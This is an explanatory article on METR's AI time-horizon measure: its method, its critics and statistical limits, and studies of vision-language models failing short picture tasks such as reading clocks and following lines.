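# Short tasks that people do easily and AI agents fail, and what they show about time horizons

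## What does a time horizon measure, and how is it calculated?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks. By November 2026 the figure had passed 24 hours. Over the same period, other researchers collected tasks that take people seconds or minutes but that these agents fail, such as fitting a jigsaw, reading a dial, noticing that a screen has changed and undoing a mistake. These failures may mean that time horizons measure only one narrow kind of competence. Judging that requires knowing which tasks METR used, whom it timed and how it calculated time horizons from the results.

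### Models, agents and benchmarks

The models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and code to produce more of it. The best known come from OpenAI (the GPT series, and o1 and o3), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A vision-language model takes images as well as text. On its own, a model gives one reply to one prompt. An agent is a model that acts in steps, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. This requires extra software called a harness, or "scaffold" in METR's terms, which passes the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In the 2025 tests, most models had a simple harness with a text command line and the programming language Python. METR gave o1 a different harness because it used tools poorly in the ordinary one, so a score always depends on both the model and the harness.

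A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a percentage, and percentages from benchmarks of different difficulty cannot be compared. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which sets out METR's method, adds that benchmark builders often select tasks that the models of the time fail, which biases comparisons with people. The paper instead places every task on a single scale, the time people take to complete it, and uses tasks chosen mostly for their realism rather than to be as hard as possible for models.

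### Timing people, running agents, fitting a curve

METR first measured how long the tasks take people. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They attempted the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

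Next the agents take the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. Every run ends as a pass or a fail; where a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. Then, for each agent separately, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates the slope, β, which measures how steeply success falls as human time doubles, and the time horizon, h. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Base 2 makes β a slope per doubling, and another base would only rescale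 it. The fit gives less weight to groups of similar tasks, so that a large family of near-duplicates doesn't dominate the result.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and σ reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/β halvings shorter than h. A slope of 0.6 fits the paper's range. Each halving of the task then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, and it takes 2.3 halvings, a factor of five, to raise the odds from even to four to one. An agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The gap is wide because success declines gradually with task length. If an agent passed every task below its horizon and failed every task above it, its 50% and 80% horizons would be the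 same.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running page of results, addresses two common misreadings. The first is that an agent with a two-hour horizon works for two hours. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The second is that the agent has a 50% chance of passing every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time evidently vary widely in difficulty for a model, even within software.

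The formula treats the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty for the AI, at least on average. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The flat stretch may be partly due to how people were timed. When METR's researchers watched recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

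### What is in the suite

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps from a software developer's day |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, some general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

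The longer tasks are recognisably skilled work. The aim of one eight-hour task is a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data. In a nine-minute task, the aim is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.

METR wrote the SWAA items because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long to distinguish early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. One item is to pick the shell script (a file of commands) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes people about three seconds. Another is to pick the file most likely to hold a password, and one of the choices is "credentials.txt". Other items involve sending an alert to the right team, routing a request, completing one word of code or doing simple arithmetic. METR timed its own staff on a web page built to measure answers of a second or two accurately. It wrote the items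 before seeing any model attempt them, then dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

These tasks are short because a professional already knows the answer. None of the item types that Kwa and colleagues describe involves a picture, and GPT-2, which METR ran on them, takes only text. Most HCAST tasks need no vision either, and an agent can solve all of them by editing text through a command line. METR chose text-based tasks because it considered the models of the time better with text. SWAA concentrates on items of 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST on tasks longer than four minutes, so the suite has few tasks that take about as long as a person might need to complete a small jigsaw or find a changed setting.

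The best-known statement about short tasks comes from the announcement that went with METR's paper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models succeeded close to 100% of the time on tasks that take people less than four minutes. It also described models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet as capable of some tasks that take experts hours, but reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. The four-minute result came from tasks involving filenames, alerts, small pieces of code and simple look-ups. It does not show that AI can do anything a person can do in four minutes, so a model that misreads a clock face does not contradict it.

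### Witkin's objections

The most extensive criticism of the measure comes from Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, who thinks the results support no meaningful conclusion. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment normally changes only when the agent acts on it. METR had listed these differences from real-world work itself, and had scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". No model in METR's 2025 paper passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. But METR also found that success on messier tasks, though lower, rose over time at a similar rate to success on less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau.

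Witkin's next criticism is that answers have leaked. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which were very probably in the models' training data. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite to their records. Of those, 11 had public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks themselves were public. METR partly answers this criticism with a small experiment on a handful of fresh, real issues from one of its own code repositories. The agents did about as well on these as the suite would predict, provided that task length is measured by how long outside contractors took.

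That proviso leads to the human times, which Witkin considers the worst fault. METR recruited largely through its own professional network and ended up with around three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest, but a typical participant could still earn more by working slowly. Participants also knew little about the specific code they were working on. On METR's own issues, the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors.

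One of those issues, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in some 30 runs between them. This looks like AI failing a trivial task unless the contractor's time is used, since nobody expected those models to be reliable on a task of an hour and a half. METR accepts the point about context and says its times probably overstate what an expert needs. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

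METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, reports that one of the paper's authors has since answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings still hold. The paper argues that the trend would matter even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. If people with the right expertise would cut the time for long tasks more than for short ones, the true growth is slower than the graph shows.

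ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, the opposite of the inflation Witkin suspects. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time. On this evidence, Witkin is right to distrust any single horizon but goes too far in dismissing the trend.

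### Current values

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and the longest horizons have become hard to measure. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released about ten weeks later, measured about 12 hours, but Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model passed nearly every task and few very long ones remained to distinguish it from a better model. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite that January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, METR was marking every measurement above 16 hours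 as unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks to measure longer time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
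| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

METR changed its suite in January and again in November 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

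The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Results were weaker on the tasks in the update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

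If the curve still had the slope it had for the 2025 models, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail a one-minute task about once in 600 attempts. This prediction applies only to the kind of tasks METR collects, which do not include solving jigsaws or reading dials.

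## What would a failed short task have to show to count against the measure?

People read three different claims into a time horizon. The strongest is that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon. A weaker claim is that, within a defined set of tasks, an agent's success rate falls predictably as the tasks take people longer. The third is that a horizon measured on software tasks also holds for other work. A single failure on a short task, such as a jigsaw puzzle, refutes the first claim, but refuting the other two takes much more evidence.

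### What would refute each claim

METR rejects the boldest claim about time horizons on its results page, that a two-hour horizon means an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours.

The claim that success falls as tasks take people longer is about rates, so a single failure cannot refute it. A critic would need to show that the success rate barely changes between short and long tasks, using many tasks of very different lengths from the same set. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats a horizon as meaningless if more than half of the models have a slope, β, below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.28, compared with about 1.8 at the slope of 0.6 typical of METR's original suite. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.25 would fail about one in 15 one-minute tasks.

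Human time predicts success poorly on some sets of tasks. Fithian cites METR's attempt to extend its method to video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant work. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, points to a case within software in a note METR published in January 2026. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of software jobs with prices attached. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, but it doesn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

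On METR's own suite, the relationship between task length and agents' success is strong overall but flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the suite changes from one-step SWAA items to HCAST tasks. The kind of task evidently matters there as well as its length.

An agent that fails a short task may have slipped, or it may be consistently unable to do the task, and the horizon curve doesn't show which is more common. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the curve could reflect a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so that long tasks are hard because they offer more chances to slip. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with METR's typical slope is consistent with this account, but equally consistent with a risk that rises or falls during a task,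 provided that tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty.

A critic who shows the same failure on several separate runs has probably found something the agent can't do, because agents mostly fail the same tasks again. If every run were independent and task length alone set the odds, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, either all passes or all failures. Fithian found that 83% were. Requiring four passes out of four gives similar evidence. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a slope of 0.6 would make the 50% horizon for four straight passes about seven times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it is only about 2.3 times shorter, but warns that runs launched together may share a technical fault.

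To refute the claim that a software horizon holds in other domains, researchers would have to time people on a second set of tasks, run the same agents on it, and find a horizon that differs by more than the measurement error. METR has done this and itself rejects the claim. Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. METR does maintain that horizons in other domains have grown at similar exponential rates. Evidence against that would be a kind of short task that agents keep failing while their software horizons double several times.

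The level may not even carry over from benchmarks to everyday work in the same field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that its staff hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Human time | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
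| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts about 88% and 79%. The gap is large, although the comparison is loose because OpenAI's agents in October were not necessarily the models with the longest horizons, and its researchers changed what they delegated over the period. The slope, however, looks similar to METR's. The second band of tasks is twice as long as the first, and its odds of success were lower by a factor of 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, compared with METR's 1.8. Two bands are limited evidence, but they suggest that as tasks take people longer, success can fall at about the same rate in two settings even when the horizon is far shorter in one of them.

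### Marcus and Davis's critique

In their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis touch on all three claims. They praise METR's tasks and most of its technical paper but criticize the chart's vertical axis, which at the time put GPT-4 at four minutes.

They first point out that the time people need depends heavily on the particular task. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer or the script has unfamiliar word breaks. Answering a question may take seconds or hours, depending on the subject, the reasoning involved and the tools available. So one could probably assemble a reasonable collection of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another of tasks that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. They conclude that the four-minute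 figure is arbitrary.

Marcus and Davis did not build these collections, and a 50% score on tasks averaging 30 seconds does not establish a 30-second horizon, because a horizon depends on how success changes with task length. METR's definition of a task also excludes some of the padding Marcus and Davis have in mind. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. It treats counting the words in a very long text the same way. But Marcus and Davis are right that the mix of tasks helps to determine the horizon, so a horizon quoted without its task set means little.

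That doesn't refute the claim that success falls predictably as tasks get longer within a defined set. GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one set and 20 minutes on another, with a steady decline in both. It also doesn't undermine the growth rate, unless changing the mix of tasks would shift later models' horizons by a different factor than earlier models' horizons.

Marcus and Davis also object that human time cannot track so many sources of difficulty with any precision. GPT-4 is a good example for them, because its four-minute time horizon falls in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. When Fithian allowed for that stretch, the estimates for several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The exact number of minutes therefore meant little for models of that generation. The objection is much weaker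 over the whole suite, whose tasks take people from seconds to many hours.

Their songwriting example raises a different problem. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. One of Fithian's conditions for a valid horizon is that human time should have the same objective meaning across tasks. Songwriting fails that condition regardless of how models perform, so it cannot be evidence that models depart from the curve.

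There is little left to dispute in the other claims. Marcus and Davis call it absurd to say that o3 can do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours, and METR agrees. Marcus and Davis suspect that software is a special case, partly because developers have probably generated a lot of extra training data for it. They credit METR's paper with discussing whether its tasks are representative, and blame social media posts about the paper for extending the result to all cognition.

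### How many short failures fit under a 27-hour horizon

An agent can have a long horizon and still fail many short tasks, even among those METR includes. A one-minute task is 10.7 halvings below a 27-hour horizon, which at a slope of 0.6 gives the predicted failure rate of one in 600. As tasks get shorter still, the predicted rate approaches zero. The formula doesn't account for failures unrelated to length, such as misreading a picture.

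A lapse rate, λ, the share of tasks that an agent fails however short they are, supplies that allowance:

p = (1 − λ)σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The chance of success now approaches 1 − λ on very short tasks instead of 1. With λ at 5%, the 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.5, so σ must equal 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526. That requires a task 0.18 halvings shorter than h, or about 11% shorter. The same steps give the other horizons.

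| Success rate | Horizon with no lapses | Horizon with 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 23.9 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 8 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 95% | 54 minutes | none |
| 99% | 8 minutes | none |

The 80% horizon falls by about 28%, and there is no longer a 95% horizon, because the agent doesn't succeed 95% of the time at any task length. Failures on one-minute tasks, almost all of them now caused by lapses, rise thirtyfold, from one in 600 to one in 19. The headline figure falls by only three hours because the agent already fails half the time near its horizon, and many of its lapses there fall on tasks it would have failed anyway.

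An 11% fall would be too small to notice in practice, because the estimates are so uncertain. Kwa gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for noise in the human times alone might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the analysis could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. An agent can also have a long 50% horizon despite a much higher lapse rate. If it failed a fifth of all tasks regardless of length, it would have no 80% horizon, but its 50% horizon would still be about 15 hours.

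The calculation holds h and β fixed, but METR's own fit would not. METR's curve has two adjustable parameters and no lapse rate, so the fit would account for failures on short tasks partly by making the slope gentler. Kwa acknowledges a related oddity in a note for METR, that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the hard tasks. Results at one task length can also distort the curve at another. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it passed none of the tasks between two and four hours long. The critique attributes the mismatch to the fitted curve.

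Averages can also hide failures in another way. As *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains, an 80% horizon can mean the task length at which an agent passes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, which is roughly what METR computes, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a task drawn at random. The second standard is harder to meet, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. It is also closer to the situation of someone who gives an agent whatever task comes up.

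This sensitivity weakens a recent criticism of the measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer than those he derives from internal work at OpenAI and Google. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, not from direct measurements. Also, if a fifth of the tasks that staff delegate were impossible as set, no agent could have an 80% horizon on them. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his article. OpenAI's success rates of 46% and 35% are better evidence of a gap, since they don't depend on where a fitted curve crosses 80%.

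Jigsaws lie outside the suite altogether, so an agent could fail every one ever made without losing a minute of its horizon.

### What the suite is too small to measure

A 99% horizon would seem to expose short failures better than the 50% horizon, which they barely move. METR doesn't publish one because, according to Kwa's note for the organisation, it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A narrower collection might miss the type of task the agent fails.

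A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent ones in a row, so an agent would need to pass at least roughly 300 tasks without a failure to justify a claim of 99% reliability. METR's original suite had 66 items of 30 seconds or less, and an agent that fails 1% of tasks would pass all 66 about half the time. Running each item more often wouldn't help much, since agents tend to get the same result each time they repeat an item.

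Faulty tasks are the other obstacle. Kwa says that measuring a 99% horizon would require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% were, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A measured lapse rate therefore includes both the agent's own failures and the suite's errors, and separating them requires evidence that people pass the same item under the same conditions. METR adds that tasks for a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them.

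Kwa concludes that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks. Where reliability is critical and checking is difficult, he thinks an agent may need to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. An agent with a 5% lapse rate would succeed at most 95% of the time, even on tasks of a few seconds, so it would fall short of that threshold.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

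Many of the best-known failures on short tasks come from adversarially selected tests, whose builders keep tasks because the models available at the time fail them. Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 picture puzzles that people find easy, and a builder keeps the 50 it failed. If the model repeats its failures, it scores 0% on the finished test while people score close to 100%. It would also score 0% if it had originally solved 500 of the puzzles, or 999. Nobody can use the score to estimate the model's lapse rate, which is how often it fails easy puzzles, without knowing how many puzzles the builder discarded.

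Selection can distort the apparent progress of later models too. Suppose a new model also solves 950 of the original 1,000 puzzles, but the 50 it fails are random. It would solve about 95% of the selected 50, so the published score would rise from 0% to about 95% with no improvement in overall ability. Dropping puzzles that people get wrong can inflate the human score in the same way.

METR's suite also involves selection. Kwa says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and he accepts that this could introduce bias despite efforts to be equally fair to people and models. Other factors favour the models. Naam argues that benchmarks lean towards cut-and-dried work because they need mechanical scoring, and Kwa says that developers can train models on anything a program can grade. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

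A selected failure is still real, because a user who needs that dial read gets a wrong reading however the test builder found the example. But one such failure doesn't show how common they are, or whether agents fail that whole kind of task or only a few odd items. To find out, researchers can write new tasks of the same kind before any model has attempted them, as METR did with its SWAA items, then time people on them and run the agents several times. If the agents still fail most of the new tasks, selection cannot explain the failures.

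## What do models misread in pictures that people read at a glance?

Critics of vision-language models usually rely on four kinds of picture question: counting where lines cross, following a line, reading a clock, and noticing that a familiar object has changed. A reader can try each without the original images.

Suppose a red line on squared paper runs from (0, 0) up to (2, 3) and down to (4, 0), and a blue line runs from (0, 2) down to (2, 1) and back up to (4, 2). A person counting the crossings would find two. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks about as simple as this one, made of lines, circles and squares. The models of 2024 did poorly on them. The researchers designed the tasks from scratch, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't raise the scores.

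*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests line following with a drawing of a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core. A winding line runs from each object to one of three coloured bins, and the lines cross on the way. With a finger, a person can trace the cup to the blue bin, the newspaper to the yellow bin and the core to the green bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two. In its written reasoning, the model followed the cup's line down the left side of the tangle and into the green bin, apparently because it switched lines at a crossing.

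In ClockBench, a test of clock reading, models have to decide whether a clock face shows a possible time and, if it does, report the hours, minutes and anything else on the dial. A face with the short hand exactly at 4 and the long hand exactly at 6 is impossible, because at half past four the short hand should be midway between 4 and 5.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses pictures of 91 well-known animals, 68 mammals and 23 birds, each altered to have one extra leg. For example, a picture shows a dog with five legs, and the question is how many legs it has.

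### Blind-Spots-Bench

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a broader set of such failures, gathered from students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In October 2025, each student proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots had got wrong. The researchers started with about 287 questions and removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. Fewer than a fifth of the remaining 235 involve reading a picture. The rest are text puzzles, such as repeating a number exactly 31 times, or requests to draw something.

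The models had no tools and attempted each question four times, or once if the answer was a drawing. Closed models are available only through their developer's service, while the developers of open models publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

| Questions | Share of test | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 46% | GPT-5.5, 84.0% | GLM-5.2, 73.8% |
| Reading a picture | 18% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.9% | Qwen3.5-122B, 48.8% |
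| Drawing a picture | 36% | Gemini 3 Pro Image, 54.8% | none tested |

The gap between closed and open models is 18 points on pictures, wider than the paper's headline figure of about 10 points, which comes from the text questions. Open models also did worse than closed models that score about the same on a general index of ability, perhaps because developers tune models for the best-known tests. *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison of one closed and one open model by the computer-vision company Roboflow, reports a wider gap on counting, 71.6 against 46.0, in results updated in November 2026.

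Two kinds of picture question were hard for every model, though there was no kind that all of them failed completely. No model scored above 60% on counting objects, and many scored between 30% and 40%. The best score on recognising attributes and patterns was 42%, though that category had only six questions. One of the six shows a word-search grid with ten words marked in colour, and a correct answer lists exactly those ten.

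Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on picture questions recurred across repeated runs, which suggests that they were mostly due to inability rather than occasional slips. The model was wrong on about a third of its attempts, and it got 23% of the questions wrong all four times. If its errors had been random, it would have gotten about 1% of the questions wrong all four times.

The benchmark has no human score, a limitation Santelmo and colleagues list, so "easy for people" rests on the judgement of the students and researchers. The test is also adversarially selected. GPT-5, already available in October 2025, scored 71% on the text questions and 38% on the picture ones, so many of the failures students found were not shared by every leading model. Scores on the picture questions have since risen quickly, from 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro eight months later, though the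 adversarial selection could account for part of that rise.

### Scores beside people's

BabyVision avoids much of the selection problem because Chen and colleagues chose its questions without regard to what models got wrong. They took about 100 images from children's textbooks and tests of visual development as examples, searched for similar pictures and wrote 388 questions of 22 kinds. They discarded pictures that depended on text or cultural knowledge and questions on which two experts disagreed. Sixteen adults with university degrees then answered every question. The results below, from January 2026, cover the whole test and the line and counting questions closest to the examples above.

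| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Metro Map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| Count Same Patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| All 22 kinds | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-5.2 on one line-following task and far worse on another, so following a line is evidently not a single skill for these models.

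Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3 to 12. Gemini 3 Pro trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. The children had one 45-minute lesson to answer the questions, an average of at most two and a quarter minutes each. For a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes on METR's suite, and with a slope of 0.6 the formula predicts that it would succeed on about 98% of tasks that take two and a quarter minutes. It scored 14.2% on BabyVision, so its horizon on software tasks did not predict its performance on children's picture puzzles.

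By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its open model, gives BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. These models could write and run Python code, whereas the January results mention no tools, so better vision doesn't account for all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues had also published the questions, and some may have ended up in training data.

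Progress on reading clocks is harder to date. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when ClockBench launched in 2025, five people read 89.1% of its 180 clocks correctly and the best model read 13.3%. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave a correct reading. People's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing produces on a 12-hour dial.

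On the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, people score 90.7% and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, scores 39.4%. The newest entry is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the leaderboard cannot show whether the models of late 2026 still fail. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on drawing clocks that show a requested time, gives indirect evidence of improvement. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, along with a specialised clock-reading program, to read the drawn clocks. They probably would not have chosen models they expected to be wrong by an hour, but their choice does not measure how accurately the models read clocks.

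### Where the detail goes missing

A typical vision-language model cuts a picture into small square patches. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Errors can arise because the encoder discards a detail, because the language model fails to use a detail the encoder kept, or because an expectation learned in training overrides what is in the picture.

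Clocks provide the clearest evidence that models answer from expectation. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), which tests models on dials and other measuring instruments, found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock images and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%, although few of the clocks showed that time. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, so the time is probably very common in training data. If lost detail were the only cause, the errors would be spread around the dial. But a model with too little detail to read a clock might also default to the most common answer, so these results don't show whether expectation overrode good information or filled in for missing information.

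Pictures of altered animals better separate the two possible causes, lost detail and expectation. A dog's fifth leg is as large as each of the other four, so an encoder that registers four legs is unlikely to miss the fifth. *Vision Language Models are Biased* also includes each picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels. Larger pictures should lead to better answers if lost detail is the cause, whereas a model that relies on expectation should keep answering "four" at every size.

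Researchers can test whether the encoder kept a detail by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output, without the language model. If the classifier can count the crossings and the full model can't, the encoder kept the information and the language model failed to use it. *Vision language models are blind* attributes the failure to the language model, and its subtitle describes models as "failing to translate detailed visual features into words".

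A rougher comparison on ClockBench supports the same conclusion. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL 235B in two versions, one that answers directly and one that first reasons at length in text. The direct version scored 39.4% and the reasoning version 14.4%. The two probably have much the same encoder. If so, the encoder's output contains enough information for at least 39% accuracy, and the reasoning version fails to use much of it. But the two versions also had different training, which could also explain the gap. On BabyVision, the reasoning version scored slightly higher, at 22.2% against 19.5%.

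Chen and colleagues call their explanation the verbalization bottleneck. They think models turn a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and so lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. As evidence, they report that training a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles raised its overall score from 13.1% to 17.9% but lowered its score on following lines and paths from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that this kind of training mainly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with tracking a line.

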